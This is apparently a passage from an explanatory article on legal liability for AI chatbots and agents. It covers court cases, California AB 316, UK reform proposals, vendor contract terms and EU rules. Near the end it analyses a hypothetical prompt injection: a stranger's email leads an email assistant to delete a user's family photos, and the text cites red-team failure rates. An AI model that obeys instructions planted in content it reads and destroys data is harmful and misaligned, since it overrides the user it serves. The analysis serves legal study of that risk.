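*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia in February 2024, is an early case about a company's responsibility for its chatbot. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, but the airline's policy didn't allow this. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal rejected this argument, found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

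Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, so the tribunal didn't need to determine whether the model, the prompt or an outdated document had caused the wrong answer. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned wrong information rather than an action such as sending a file. It also doesn't show whether Air Canada could have recovered the money from a supplier.

Two American cases show that suppliers can also face claims. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued the company whose software screened applications for employers. In July 2024, a federal court in California let part of the claim proceed on the theory that employers had delegated hiring decisions to Workday, making it their agent in the legal sense.

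In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her son, who had used the company's chatbots. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida ruled that she could also pursue Google as the maker of a component, because she had plausibly alleged that Google helped integrate its models into the product. The court ruled at an early stage of the case, when it had to assume that her allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether Google was liable.

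Since January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still present evidence about causation and other parties' share of the fault. A provider and an integrator could therefore each use experiments to argue that the other's component was at fault.

The UK may move closer to the EU's approach. In October 2026, the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, proposed treating software and AI systems as products under the UK's strict liability rules. Legal 500 reports that the Commission's final recommendations are due in late 2027, after which the government will decide whether to legislate.

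### What contracts change

In their standard business terms published in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic protected customers mainly against claims that the service or its outputs infringed intellectual property. Both companies made customers responsible for checking whether outputs suited their purpose, with human review where appropriate, and generally capped their own liability at the fees paid over the previous 12 months. A claim over a leaked invoice is not an intellectual property claim, so an integrator on those terms would probably bear most of the loss, even with strong evidence that the model was at fault. Large customers may negotiate better terms.

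Integrators can pass losses on to their own customers in the same way. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan makes clients bear losses caused by its AI agent. But Product Law Perspective (2026) notes that under the new Directive, contracts can't exclude or limit liability to injured people. A contract can still determine which firm finally pays.

### The email assistant under the EU rules

The AI Act has little bearing on the original invoice leak. If the integrator has kept the assistant to ordinary office mail, the assistant isn't high-risk and Article 25 doesn't require a written agreement with the model provider. The provider still has to supply the documentation on the model's limitations.

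The Product Liability Directive doesn't help the customer either. The customer is a company, and a leaked invoice isn't an injury, damaged property or destroyed data. The company would have to rely on its contract with the integrator or on national law. If the invoice contained personal data, the people concerned might also have a claim under data protection law.

Now suppose that a private user buys a version of the assistant that can delete files, after the new rules have taken effect. A stranger's email tells it to delete a folder of family photos, and it does so. The user can claim for the lost data from the integrator, and also from the model provider if the model was a defective component. The stranger's part in the attack doesn't reduce either firm's liability to the user. If the failure rates match those from the earlier triage, each party would want different evidence:

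| Party | What it wants to prove | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| User | The assistant deleted the photos and wasn't reasonably safe | The trace, the state of the folder before and after, and similar products that ask before deleting |
| Integrator, against the user | The assistant was as safe as people could expect | Test results, warnings to users and a comparison with similar products |
| Integrator, against the provider | The model was defective | Failures in a minimal scaffold (2.5%), frozen-context tests in which other models refuse, and gaps in the provider's documentation |
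| Model provider | The assistant's design caused the defect | The higher failure rate in the integrator's scaffold (12%), other models' failures there (4% and 7%), and the absence of a confirmation step |

The provider could not rely on the missing confirmation step alone, because the model still proposed the deletion. To assess the integrator's claim, a court would have to decide whether a model that fails in 2.5% of runs in a minimal scaffold is defective. If the court found both the model and the assistant's design at fault, it would have to interpret the component defence, which is simplest to apply when the design alone explains the defect.

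The user can claim the full amount from the integrator without waiting for the two firms to settle who is responsible. To recover some of that money from the model provider, the integrator will need the same records as a good red-team report. Some of them may exist only on the provider's servers, so the integrator should secure access to them in the contract before anything goes wrong.
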